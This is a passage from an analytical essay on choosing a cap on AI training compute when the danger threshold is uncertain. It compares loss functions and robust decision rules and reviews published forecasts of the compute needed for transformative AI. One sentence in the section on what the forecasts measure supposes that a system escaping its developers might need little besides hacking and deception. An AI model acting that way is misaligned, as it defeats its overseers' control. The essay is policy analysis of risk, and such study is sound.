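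If the manager knew the critical level, the best policy would be never to cross it, whether crossing it did minor damage or ruined the aquifer. The size of the penalty affects the policy only because the critical level is uncertain. Similarly, if negotiators knew X, they would set the cap there and would have no reason to estimate K.

The manager also learns from experience that any level the water has already reached without trouble is safe. Tsur and Zemel show that the best policy is therefore to hold the water steady anywhere within a range of levels. Within this range, pumping the water lower would bring a risk that outweighs the benefit, but letting it rise would give up benefits without reducing any risk. The final level therefore depends on the starting level. If the penalty is large enough, the range extends up to a full aquifer, and lowering the water is never worth the risk.

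For compute, this means that if developers have safely reached a level where the hazard rate is already above b/K, the best cap is that level. A lower cap would give up benefits without removing any danger, as long as better algorithms don't lower X in the meantime. The hazard rate at 27 is the chance that danger begins there given that it has not begun earlier, so learning that 26 is safe doesn't change it. That news does change the chance of overshoot, which the quantile rule uses. Because the hazard rate stays the same, Tsur and Zemel's manager never has to revise his plan unless the seawater arrives, though if it never does, he never finds out whether he could have pumped more.

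All this assumes that danger begins at a fixed level. Tsur and Zemel contrast that case with events that chance can trigger at any time, such as pollution drifting in from a neighbouring source. Then a level that was safe last year may not be safe now, and the range of resting points disappears. In his work on risk ceilings, Gan makes a similar distinction for AI between step hazard, the danger from each advance to a stronger model, and state hazard, the danger from each month that a model of a given strength is in use. A pause stops the step hazard but not the state hazard. The fixed-cost model of the cap includes only step hazard, so it leaves out any risk from models below the cap that people keep running.

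State hazard can even weaken the case for restraint. Tsur and Zemel find that if a ruinous event is equally likely whatever the water level, the manager should pump faster than without the threat, to collect the benefits while they last. Somebody who believes catastrophe will come from a source the treaty can't control could make the same argument against a cap. That argument assumes the cap has no effect on the chance of catastrophe. If the cap reduces that chance even somewhat, the hazard condition applies to the part it reduces.

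*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) adds an unknown temperature threshold to a model of the world economy and climate. In an earlier working paper, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012), crossing the threshold permanently makes the climate more sensitive to carbon dioxide or weakens the forests and oceans that absorb the gas. The threshold is equally likely to be at any temperature between the highest one so far and an upper bound of 4.27°C. A further tenth of a degree of warming therefore has a 5% chance of crossing it when the upper bound is 2 degrees away, and a 10% chance when it is 1 degree away. Because the hazard rate rises, the problem of an all-or-nothing policy does not arise.

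In the model, the possibility of crossing the threshold raises the policymaker's best carbon tax mainly through what Lemoine and Traeger call the marginal hazard effect, which is the extra chance of crossing from one more unit of emissions, times the loss from crossing. This is the K·f(T) of the compute cap, except that their K is not fixed. It is the difference between the best people could do before the change and the best they could do after it, so it depends on when the change happens and how well they adapt. Without a threshold, the best tax for 2015 was about $10 a tonne of carbon dioxide. With the most severe thresholds, it was $13.5 to $14. Peak warming fell from 3.3°C to between 2.8°C and 3.2°C. The published article likewise reports a reduction of up to 0.5°C, and finds that the effect on the tax grows over time.

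These changes are moderate for a threat of irreversible damage, partly because the loss in their model is large but not ruinous, and partly because the chance of crossing the threshold in any given year is small. They also depend on the assumed distribution. When Lemoine and Traeger raised the upper bound to 9°C, the best policy approached the one without a threshold, and when they lowered it to 3°C, the 2015 tax rose to as much as $16.5. Greater uncertainty justified less caution here because a higher upper bound moves probability away from the temperatures that the world is about to reach. Widening the bell curve for X lowered the compute cap because it moves probability towards the low levels of compute where the cap would be. Being very uncertain is therefore not a reason for a lower cap unless we also know in which direction the uncertainty moves the probability.

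Like the aquifer, the climate can have resting points. In a version of the model in which temperature responds to emissions at once, the best policy holds temperature at the edge of the known safe region for most of a century. In the full model, warming lags behind emissions, and the best policy doesn't hold temperature exactly at the edge because doing so becomes too expensive. Training compute is closer to the version without the lag, since a developer can choose a run's size before it starts.

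The all-or-nothing problem also appears in the literature on tipping points. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2025) models a manager who draws on a reserve that fluctuates at random and collapses into a worse state below an unknown level. Sometimes the best policy is to let the reserve grow to a certain boundary and extract the excess, and sometimes it is to take a lump sum first. In a third situation, no best policy exists. The manager would like to take one large lump and stop just short of the threshold, but he doesn't know where it is. Extracting faster is always slightly better, so in the limit he finds the threshold as fast as possible. For a compute cap, this would mean scaling up as fast as possible until training reached the danger point. The theory of tipping points therefore doesn't show that an unknown threshold always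 calls for restraint.

A regulator could also turn the hazard condition into a price. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Regulating Environmental Threats*, propose a hazard tax on activities that make the event more likely. For compute, the tax on a small step would be the hazard rate times K, and developers would stop when the next step was worth less to them than the tax. Unlike a cap, this works only if developers' benefit from a step is close to the public's and the regulator trusts a price to prevent a step that must not be taken.

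### Losses that are neither straight nor flat

Harm could also grow faster than the overshoot. One way to model this is to square the errors, so that the loss is a·(T − X)² if the cap is too high and b·(X − T)² if it is too low. The ratio r = a/b then means what it did for the quantile rule: an overshoot of any given size is r times as bad as an undershoot of the same size. The expected loss is lowest where

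r·E[max(T − X, 0)] = E[max(X − T, 0)]

At the best cap, the expected undershoot is r times the expected overshoot. Whitney Newey and James Powell called this point an expectile in 1987. Expectiles generalize the mean as quantiles generalize the median, and when r is 1 the expectile is the mean.

In the illustrative distribution, the best caps are 26.6 for r = 10, 25.4 for r = 100 and 24.3 for r = 1,000. All are higher than the quantile rule's caps, by up to one order of magnitude. This is because squaring penalizes large undershoots heavily as well as large overshoots, and low caps undershoot by several orders of magnitude nearly every time, while the rare overshoots are small. A negotiator who wants a lower cap because the harm from overshoot accelerates must also argue that the cost of undershoot does not.

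The expectile also depends on the whole distribution, including the part far above the cap. Two governments that agree only about the lower tail could settle on the same cap under the quantile rule, but not under the expectile. If there is any chance that no amount of compute is dangerous, no finite cap satisfies the expectile condition. Measuring compute in FLOP instead of orders of magnitude also changes the cap. The expectile is therefore a poor way to set a compute cap.

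Hal Varian, an economist, proposed a loss in 1975 that treats the two errors differently. He was interested in how cities value houses for tax. If the city values a house too low, it loses a proportional amount of revenue, and if it values a house too high, the owner may appeal, which can be very expensive. His loss, called LINEX, is close to linear on one side and exponential on the other. For the cap it is

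L(T, X) = (b/c)·(e^(c(T − X)) − c(T − X) − 1)

A cap that is far too low costs about b for each further order of magnitude, as before. Harm from overshoot multiplies by e^c with each order of magnitude, once the overshoot is large enough for the exponential to dominate. The expected loss is lowest where the average of e^(c(T − X)) equals 1, and if X follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the solution is

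T = μ − c·σ²/2

So the best cap is the mean minus a term that grows with the variance. The natural value of c is about 2.3, which makes harm grow in proportion to compute, tenfold for each order of magnitude of overshoot. An overshoot of one order of magnitude is then about 5 times as bad as an equal undershoot, and an overshoot of three is about 170 times as bad. In the illustrative distribution the best cap is 28 − 2.6 = 25.4. This cap is also the harmonic mean of the danger point in FLOP (one divided by the average of one over the danger point), which gives most weight to the smallest values.

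The LINEX cap is very sensitive to uncertainty because it depends on σ². Doubling the standard deviation to 3 lowers the cap from 25.4 to 17.6, more than twice the drop under the quantile rule with r at 100. With a logistic distribution of the same width, which has thicker tails, the harm in the lower tail grows faster than the probability shrinks. The expected loss is then infinite for every cap, so LINEX can't be used to choose one. Exponentially growing loss is also unrealistic, because there is a limit to how much harm a catastrophe can do. The fixed-cost model starts from this observation.

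Of the three alternatives, the fixed cost seems closest to what people fear from loss of control. It is also the only one that can leave the negotiators with an all-or-nothing choice.

### When only the mean and the spread are known

So far the negotiators have had a full distribution for X. Suppose they have only its mean and standard deviation, perhaps because they pooled the views of forecasters who agree on little else. Herbert Scarf solved the newsvendor's version of this problem in 1958. For each possible order, he found the lowest expected profit that any distribution of demand with the given mean and standard deviation could produce, and then chose the order that makes this minimum as high as possible.

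Scarf's method can be followed in three steps. For any cap T, the average distance between X and T, counting both directions, can't be more than √(σ² + (T − μ)²). The difference between the average undershoot and the average overshoot is always μ − T, whatever the distribution. These two facts put a limit on each average, and so on the expected loss. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) sets out this calculation with separate costs for ordering too much and too little. The straight-line loss, with costs a and b, then has its smallest worst case at

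T = μ − (σ/2)·(√r − 1/√r)

When r is 1, this is the mean. As r increases, the cap falls roughly with the square root of r, which is much faster than it would with a bell curve.

| Cost ratio r | Cap from the bell curve | Scarf's cap | Worst case for Scarf's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.0 | 25.9 | 9% chance that X is 23.3, otherwise 28.5 |
| 100 | 24.5 | 20.6 | 1% chance that X is 13.0, otherwise 28.15 |
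| 1,000 | 23.4 | 4.3 | 0.1% chance that X is −19.4, otherwise 28.05 |

For r = 10, the two caps are practically the same. Scarf found that his rule stays very close to the answer for a bell-shaped distribution when the critical fractile is between 5% and 95%, according to Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018) in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*. For a cap, the 5% limit corresponds to a cost ratio of 19, so people who think overshoot is ten times as bad as undershoot need not worry much about the exact shape of the distribution.

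For r = 100, the critical fractile is 1% and the two caps differ by a factor of about 8,000. Scarf's cap is 10^20.6 FLOP, which a single A100 chip performs in about two weeks, so it would prohibit nearly all modern AI. At r = 1,000, it would prohibit any training run over 20,000 operations.

The worst cases in the last column explain these figures. For any cap, the worst distribution has just two possible values of X, at equal distances on either side of the cap. For the best cap, the lower value is √r standard deviations below the mean and has a probability of 1/(1 + r). With r at 100, Scarf's rule guards against a 1% chance that danger begins at 10^13 FLOP, which an A100 performs in a thirtieth of a second. With r at 1,000, it guards against danger that begins below a single FLOP. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of such worst-case methods, points out that the worst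 distribution changes with the decision, so it isn't anyone's estimate of X. If the negotiators chose a cap of 10^24.5 FLOP, the worst case would be a 4% chance that danger begins at 10^20.7 FLOP.

The usual objection is that these cases are unrealistic. Das and colleagues quote Wang, Glynn and Ye, who argue that the rule may protect against overly conservative scenarios and do badly in likelier ones. For r = 100, with losses in units of b, Scarf's cap has an expected loss of 7.4 if the bell curve is right, against 4.0 for the quantile cap. In the worst case for each cap, the expected loss is 15.0 for Scarf's and 19.0 for the quantile cap. Scarf's rule therefore loses 3.4 more in the likely case and 4.0 less in the worst one. That trade would be reasonable only if the worst case were about as likely as the bell curve.

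Das and colleagues defend the rule differently. They argue that nobody has to believe in the two-point distribution, since only the quantity the rule recommends matters in practice. That quantity is also the best one for somebody who believes in a particular Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which is smooth and has tails so heavy that its variance is infinite. In one of their experiments, they mixed a small amount of a heavy-tailed distribution into an ordinary one, and at high critical fractiles the robust order did better than the order that was best for the ordinary distribution alone. The cap of 24.5 is therefore too high if there is a modest chance that the lower tail is much heavier than a bell curve's.

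But the same argument shows the problem with 20.6 as a compute cap. Someone with those Student-t beliefs thinks there is a 1% chance that danger begins below 10^20.6 FLOP. Developers have trained many models with thousands of times more than that, and DeepSeek used about 10,000 times more for R1. Scarf's rule uses only the mean and standard deviation of X. A shop might know only a rough average and spread of demand for a product it has never sold, but people know more than that about X.

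Suppose we put some of that knowledge back, and the negotiators are sure that danger can't begin below 24. Das and colleagues give the version of Scarf's rule for a quantity with a lower limit. It says to order nothing if the critical fractile is too low, which here means setting the cap at the lower limit. With a mean of 28 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the cap is exactly 24 for every cost ratio above 7.1. Just below that ratio it is 26.3, so a tiny change in r can move the cap by more than two orders of magnitude. The lower limit raises the cap from 20.6 to 24 when r = 100, but lowers it from 25.9 to 24 when r = 10. Above the threshold, whoever chooses the lower limit sets the cap, and the forecasts of the mean and spread no longer affect it.

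A low cap from Scarf's rule is therefore mainly a reason not to use the rule at high cost ratios, but it also shows how much the cap depends on the tail. When r is 100, two distributions with the same mean and spread can justify caps four orders of magnitude apart, so a forecast like "the median forecast is 28, give or take 1.5" is far from enough to set the cap.

Li, Mao and Valimoradi (2025) offer a less drastic way to allow for doubt about the distribution. *Reconciling Risk-Aversion Paradoxes in the Distribution-Free Newsvendor Problem* extends Scarf's rule to sellers who dislike risk. Its worst-case distributions can spread over many values, which they consider more realistic than two isolated points. They find that a more cautious seller may order more if leftovers are cheap, but always orders less if leftovers are expensive. The expensive case corresponds to a cap with a high cost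 ratio.

Another approach keeps the distribution and gives extra weight to outcomes whose probabilities are poorly understood. In their climate model, Lemoine and Traeger varied this aversion to unknown probabilities from none to an extreme level, and the best carbon tax for 2015 rose by only 6%. For 2050 it rose by 12% with one kind of threshold and 7% with the other. A later article, *Ambiguous tipping points* (2016), also reports only a small increase. This is partly because the annual chance of crossing the threshold in these models is so small that it stays small even when the planner inflates it. Scarf's rule reaches its extreme caps because it lets a distrustful planner assume any distribution with the given mean and standard deviation.

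## Forecasts of the compute at which danger begins

Every rule so far starts from a probability distribution for X, but no forecaster seems to have published one. Several forecasters have instead estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Negotiators would have to start from those estimates and then ask whether danger might begin with less compute.

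### Estimates based on the brain

The best-known estimate comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a long draft written at the foundation Open Philanthropy. She asked how much compute developers would need to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Her main method was to compare the model with a human brain:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the compute the model uses for each second of human-like thought. She put it at about 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and she expected about 3 × 10¹⁴ of them, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. K and α are estimated from how the number of training examples needed grew with the size of past models. H is the length of one training example, measured in the seconds a person would take to experience it.

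Cotra was least sure about H. A model learning to predict the next word needs examples about a second long, but one learning to run a research project might need examples that last years. A year has about 30 million seconds, so lengthening the examples from one second to one year adds 7.5 orders of magnitude. Her median is therefore 31 if short examples are enough and 38 if the model needs very long ones.

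She also considered three quite different starting points, and gave each possibility a weight:

| Hypothesis | Basis for the training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one human brain computes as it learns, plus about three orders of magnitude | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
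| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with examples of months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal nervous systems have computed since they first evolved | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | 10% |

The hypotheses above and below the medium horizon each get 35% of the weight, so her overall median is close to the medium-horizon median, roughly 35. The low end matters more for a cap. Half of the short-horizon hypothesis lies below 31, which alone gives at least a 10% chance that the requirement is below 31. With a cost ratio of 10, the cap is the 9.1% quantile, so it would also be below 31, more than four orders of magnitude under the median.

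Cotra then adjusted for the fact that transformative AI had not yet been built. AlphaStar, an AI that plays StarCraft II, had taken about 10²³ FLOP and about a million dollars to train. If that much compute were enough for transformative AI, she reasoned, some company would probably have built it already. She therefore set the probability below 10²³ FLOP to about zero and reduced it between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller reductions at higher values. This removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime hypothesis and 10% under the short-horizon one.

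At high cost ratios, a cap based on her distribution would therefore depend heavily on an argument about what companies would have found profitable by 2020. The argument is reasonable for transformative AI, which would be very profitable, but much weaker for a model that could help someone design a pathogen, because companies might not have seen a way to profit from it.

Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, explains why even 2040 now looks late. She had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Including growth in spending and hardware, developers' compute, adjusted for better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she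 expected. She had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

That error changed the date, but it does not show that her requirement was wrong in terms of 2020 algorithms. It does make the requirement a poor guide to a cap today, since a system that needed 10³⁵ FLOP in 2020 would need far less now. Astral Codex Ten also argues that events have ruled out the short horizon, since AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and that the average would barely move if only the medium horizon were left. But the average is the wrong figure to check for a cap, because dropping the short-horizon and lifetime hypotheses would remove a quarter of the probability from the bottom of the distribution and raise the 1% quantile sharply, even if the median stayed the same.

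### Models that start from the same requirement

Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model kept Cotra's method of estimating the compute requirement and added a feedback loop, in which AI that can do part of AI research speeds up the rest. Davidson split software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) it takes to automate all of them than to automate 20%. Adding the feedback loop moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Astral Codex Ten reports that when John Crox reran the model in 2025 with measured growth rates, it gave 2030.

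*GATE* (2025), an economic model by the research institute Epoch AI, also takes its requirement from Cotra. In the model, investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The central requirement for full automation is 36.5, with a range from 33 to 41, and users can change these numbers. Epoch AI warns that the model leaves out data supply and treats algorithmic progress as a single multiplier, though some improvements may help more at one scale than at another. Because Davidson and Epoch AI both borrowed from Cotra, their agreement with her about the requirement is hardly independent evidence for it.

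A lower estimate comes from a paper that is very sceptical about transformative AI, partly because it questions whether the world could build chip factories and power plants fast enough. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) puts the compute for training a human-level system at 27 to 32, in an optimistic scenario where AI needs only about a thousandth of the brain's computation. If that range held 80% of the probability, a bell curve fitted to it would give a cap of 26.9 at r = 10 and 25.0 at r = 100. Somebody can therefore think that transformative AI is decades away and still have no reason to want a high cap, because the growth rate of compute affects the date but not the cap.

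### Estimates from scaling laws

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, base their forecast on a scaling law instead of a comparison with the brain. A scaling law is a formula that relates the size of a training run to how well the resulting language model predicts text. Their method, the Direct Approach, assumes that if a judge can't tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model is as good at science as the scientist. They then estimate how much compute it takes to fool the judge for the length of a paper.

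The scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted to more than 400 language models, is

L = E + A·N^(−a) + B·D^(−b)

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because people's writing isn't fully predictable. The exponents a and b here are unrelated to the marginal costs of the cap. Epoch AI uses central values of 306 for A, 411 for B, 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b.

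The difference L − E is also the average evidence that each token gives a perfect judge about whether a machine wrote it. A judge who starts at even odds needs about 2.2 units of evidence (the natural logarithm of 9) to be 90% sure, and so must read about 2.2/(L − E) tokens. People are worse judges, and Epoch AI's staff guessed in an internal poll that a person needs about 53 times as many tokens. They also guessed that the model should be able to fool people for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, a range with a geometric midpoint of about 21,000.

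These inputs give a rough compute requirement. If a person needs 21,000 tokens, a perfect judge needs about 400, so L − E has to be about 0.0055. The model that reaches this gap with the least compute has about 10¹⁵ parameters and trains on about 2 × 10¹⁸ tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is about 10³⁴ FLOP.

That amount of text is nearly 200 million words for every person alive, so the calculation uses a formula far outside the range where anyone has tested it. The result is also extremely sensitive to Epoch AI's two guesses. Because of the exponents in the scaling law, a tenfold increase in the number of tokens a perfect judge needs raises the requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude. The spread in the two guesses alone gives the requirement a standard deviation of about 7 orders of magnitude. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*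 found a similar sensitivity when it changed the guesses in Epoch AI's interactive version.

Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound, because developers may find a way to automate science that takes less compute than imitating scientists word for word. To get a central estimate from this bound, it moved the whole distribution towards 25, so that each value is five sevenths as far from 25 as before. This lowers the median from 34 to about 31.5 and the standard deviation to about 5. Epoch AI also lowered the probability of small requirements, since training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest in 2023, had not produced transformative AI. These figures assume the algorithms of 2023. With growth in compute and improvements in algorithms included, the model gave a median of 2029 and a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, which did not happen.

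An upper bound on the compute needed for transformative AI is useful for predicting when it will be affordable. But the negotiators need to know how low X could be, and the Direct Approach is little help with that. At the low end, the estimate depends mostly on the factor of five sevenths, which is a guess.

### Estimates from benchmarks

*AI Futures Model* (2025) also does without comparisons to the brain. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that produced it, thinks the performance of actual models is now better evidence. The forecast uses a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems: the length of coding task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. The forecasters extrapolate how this length grows with effective compute, and guess how long it must be before AI can replace all the programmers at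 an AI company. Together these give the effective compute required for such a system, which they call an automated coder. Later stages model AI that chooses research directions as well as the best human researchers, and eventually superintelligence.

The group reports its main results as dates. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used his judgment to adjust the model's results and gave mid-2027 as his 10% quantile, mid-2032 as his median and 2085 as his 90% quantile. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

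A forecast date can be converted into compute if the growth rate is unlikely to change much before then. The largest training runs used about 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. If they grew fivefold each year, they would reach about 10²⁸ in mid-2027, so Lifland's original forecast implied about a 10% chance of an automated coder by the time runs reached that size. The same calculation puts his median above 10³¹ FLOP, but it assumes nine years of steady growth, and the AI Futures Project itself thinks there is a significant chance that growth will slow soon.

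METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that the group's conclusions hold up fairly well in a much simpler model. The two main remaining uncertainties were how to measure algorithmic progress and how the share of real tasks that AI can do depends on effective compute. The second is nearly the same question as where X is.

### Why scaling laws can't find the danger point

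MIRI has a more basic objection to forecasts of this kind. Companies can predict a large model's loss by training small models and applying scaling laws. But a low loss isn't dangerous in itself, and scaling laws don't show whether a loss slightly closer to E comes with the ability to do AI research. Forecasters have to link the loss to an ability, either with an argument like Barnett and Besiroglu's or by showing that the loss tracks scores on a benchmark. If they use a benchmark, it must also match what the model can do in real use, which is notoriously hard to ensure.

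MIRI adds that a scaling law holds only while the algorithms and the quality of the data stay the same, and both are improving quickly. It allows that solid predictions might become possible if an agreement stopped that progress. If so, later caps could be set with more information than the first.

The objection is strong against anyone who claims to know X to within an order of magnitude. It is weaker against the quantile rule, because a person can hold a wide distribution over X without a law that predicts abilities. But nobody can measure how wide that distribution should be.

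### What the forecasts measure

None of these forecasts is about the first dangerous system. The blog Cold Takes, which summarises Cotra's work, describes transformative AI as AI that can do essentially everything people do to advance science and technology. GATE's compute requirement is for full automation, and the AI Futures Project's nearest milestone covers only coding. A system needs only a small part of a scientist's abilities to help an amateur make a biological weapon. To escape its developers, a system might need to be good at little besides hacking and deception.

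X could also be higher than the compute required for transformative AI, because a system that automates science might turn out to be controllable. But most people who want a cap worry about systems well short of full automation, and for them the published forecasts are too high as estimates of X.

Davidson's gap between automating 20% and 100% of tasks suggests a way to correct this. The negotiators could estimate how many orders of magnitude less compute is needed for danger to begin than for full automation, and subtract that from the forecast. The corrected forecast would be lower, and also wider because this estimate is uncertain too.

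### Caps from two of the forecasts

One could still treat the forecasts of transformative AI as distributions for X. For GATE, a normal distribution with a median of 36.5 has a standard deviation of 2.7 if the lower end of the range, 33, is the 10% quantile, and 2.1 if it is the 5% quantile. For the Direct Approach, the rough figures above give a median of 31.5 and a standard deviation of 5.0.

| Forecast | Cap at r = 10 | Cap at r = 100 |
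|---|---|---|
| GATE, if 33 is the 10% quantile | 32.9 | 30.1 |
| GATE, if 33 is the 5% quantile | 33.7 | 31.5 |
| Direct Approach | 24.9 | 19.9 |

The medians differ by 5 orders of magnitude, but at r = 100 the caps differ by at least 10 orders of magnitude. The higher cap would restrict nobody for years. The lower cap is 10^19.9 FLOP, which a single A100 chip performs in about three days.

The low cap results only from the width of the bell curve, which assigns a 10% chance to requirements below 10²⁵ FLOP, a level developers had already reached. Epoch AI's update removed much of that probability. A cruder approach is to delete everything below 10²⁵ FLOP and scale up the rest, which gives caps (in log₁₀ FLOP) of 26.9 for r = 10 and 25.3 for r = 100. The cap for r = 100 is close to the cutoff, much as Scarf's rule put the cap at the lower limit for X.

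GATE's figures show how much the step from transformative AI to danger could matter. Suppose, for illustration, that danger begins 4 orders of magnitude before full automation, with a standard deviation of 2. With 33 as the 10% quantile of the original forecast, X then has a median of 32.5 and a standard deviation of 3.4. The cap falls from 32.9 to 28.0 for r = 10, and from 30.1 to 24.6 for r = 100. The second drop is 5.5 orders of magnitude, more than the 4 between danger and full automation, because the added uncertainty also lowers the cap. These figures still assume Cotra's algorithms, so a cap for today's would be lower.

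### Averaging forecasters who disagree

Negotiators would probably consult several forecasters and combine their answers. The usual way is to average their probabilities. For example, if two equally weighted experts each have a bell curve for X with a standard deviation of 1, one centered at 26 and the other at 32, then the combined probability that X is below a cap at T is the average of the two experts' probabilities.

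At low caps, the optimist, at 32, adds almost nothing to the combined chance. The combined chance is therefore 1% when the pessimist's own chance is 2%, which happens at 23.9, or about 10²⁴ FLOP. Raising the optimist's estimate from 32 to 40 would not change this answer, but lowering the pessimist's from 26 to 25 would reduce it by a factor of ten.

Even a large cut in the pessimist's weight doesn't change this much:

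| Weight on the expert at 26 | 1% quantile of the average |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9 |
| 10% | 24.7 |
| 1% | 28.3 |
| 0% | 29.7 |

Reducing her weight from 50% to 10% raises the cap by less than one order of magnitude. The cap rises sharply only when her weight nears the critical fractile, and at that point negotiators can nearly ignore her. When r is 100, an expert's forecast matters as long as she has more than about a 1% chance of being right.

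Cotra's distribution is also an average, with hypotheses in place of experts. She called the lifetime hypothesis unlikely and gave it a weight of 5%. With r at 100, the cap falls at about the 1% quantile of the whole distribution. Since 1% is a fifth of 5%, the cap would be no higher than the 20% quantile of the lifetime hypothesis. A cap based on her distribution would therefore depend mostly on the hypothesis she believed least.

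Another way to combine the two experts' forecasts is to average their 1% quantiles, 23.7 and 29.7, which gives 26.7. But the pessimist thinks there is a 75% chance that X is below 26.7, so anybody who gives her even odds of being right should expect a 37% chance of overshoot. One could also fit a single bell curve to the mean and spread of the combined distribution, 29 and 3.2. Its 1% quantile is 21.6, and even the pessimist thinks the chance that X is below that is less than one in 100,000.

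Averaging two experts' quantiles makes sense if they are making noisy readings of the same evidence, since their errors then partly cancel. Averaging their probabilities makes more sense if they have different theories and at most one is right. The disagreement about X is mostly of the second kind, because it is about whether the brain, a scaling law or a benchmark is the right guide, and the answer to that isn't a compromise between them.

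This gives whoever picks the panel a lot of power. One additional pessimist can lower the cap by several orders of magnitude, while an additional optimist hardly raises it. A forecaster who wants a low cap also has an incentive to exaggerate, and nobody could prove that she had, because X is observed at most once. The average can also make the hazard condition unreliable, because the combined hazard rate falls from 27% per order of magnitude at 26 to about 1% at 29.

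### Whether anyone can estimate a 0.1% quantile

A cost ratio of about 1,000 calls for the 0.1% quantile. Checking a forecaster's 1% quantiles would take about 300 separate forecasts in which the true value never fell below the quantile, because with fewer the forecaster could easily have been lucky. Checking 0.1% quantiles would take about 3,000. Nobody has a record like that for questions that resemble X, and it is hard to think of 3,000 such questions.

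The records that do exist aren't encouraging. Astral Codex Ten points out that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by what is now the median forecast date. Transformative AI hasn't arrived yet, so this isn't strictly a miss, and one miss at 10% would prove little. But the model made early dates look much less likely than they were because it left out an uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised it for treating the rate of algorithmic progress as a fixed number when it should have been a distribution.

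Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the answers depended heavily on whether the survey asked for the chance of a milestone by a given year or for the year that matched a given chance. A negotiator could ask experts how likely danger is below 10²⁵ FLOP, or at what compute the chance of danger reaches 1%. Consistent experts would give matching answers to both questions, but the survey suggests that the answers often won't match.

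Better forecasters would still face another limit, because very low quantiles can depend on what they would believe if their models were wrong. Suppose a forecaster's model gives the illustrative distribution, with its 0.1% quantile at 23.4, but she thinks there is a 2% chance that the model is wrong. In that case she would use a much wider bell curve, with the same median and a standard deviation of 4. Allowing for that chance moves her 0.1% quantile to 21.4, a hundred times lower in compute. This quantile depends almost entirely on the wider curve. It is that curve's 5% quantile, because 0.1% is a twentieth of 2%. Her 9.1% quantile, which negotiators need for r = 10, is still about 26.0.

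Forecasts can probably support a cap at a cost ratio of 10, if people agree on what counts as dangerous and whose forecasts to use. At 100 they are close to guesswork, and at 1,000 they reflect how much the forecaster trusts her own methods. Negotiators who believe the ratio is that high would do better to look for direct evidence that a given amount of compute is safe.

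## What trained models and better algorithms do to the estimate

Developers have already trained models with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. If those models are safe, danger can't begin at or below the amount of compute they took, so every forecast for X should exclude those amounts. But X also falls over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. An amount that was safe two years ago may not be safe now.

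### What a safe model proves

Suppose everyone is sure that training runs up to 26.7, or about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, are safe. The illustrative distribution gave a 19.3% chance that X is below 26.7. If the negotiators delete that part and scale up the rest, as with the Direct Approach, the chance of overshoot for a cap T above 26.7 becomes

(F(T) − F(26.7)) / (1 − F(26.7))

With r at 100, the best cap is 26.74, where this equals 0.99%. In FLOP, that is about 10% above the safe level and about 170 times the old cap of 24.5. The rule can never put the cap below 26.7, because raising a cap that has no chance of overshoot brings only benefits.

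The cap is roughly 1/(r·h) orders of magnitude above the safe level, where h is the hazard rate just above the safe level, which is 23% per order of magnitude here. When r is 10, the cap is 10^27.1 FLOP, a little over twice the safe level. When r is 1,000, the cap is only 1% above the safe level. If the catastrophe has a fixed cost of 100b, the hazard condition puts the cap exactly at the safe level.

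This evidence matters mostly to people who expect X to be low. Someone whose median for X is 32, with the same standard deviation, would already have chosen a cap of 28.5 and would barely change it after learning that 26.7 is safe.

Few people are completely sure, though. Let d be the chance that people would have noticed by now if danger had begun at or below 26.7. If nobody has noticed any, Bayes' rule gives the chance that X is nevertheless below 26.7:

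0.193·(1 − d) / (0.807 + 0.193·(1 − d))

| Chance that people would have noticed, d | Remaining chance that X is below 26.7 | Best cap, r = 10 | Best cap, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.3% | 26.0 | 24.5 |
| 50% | 10.7% | 26.5 | 24.9 |
| 90% | 2.3% | 27.0 | 25.9 |
| 96% | 0.9% | 27.0 | 26.7 |
| 100% | 0% | 27.1 | 26.7 |

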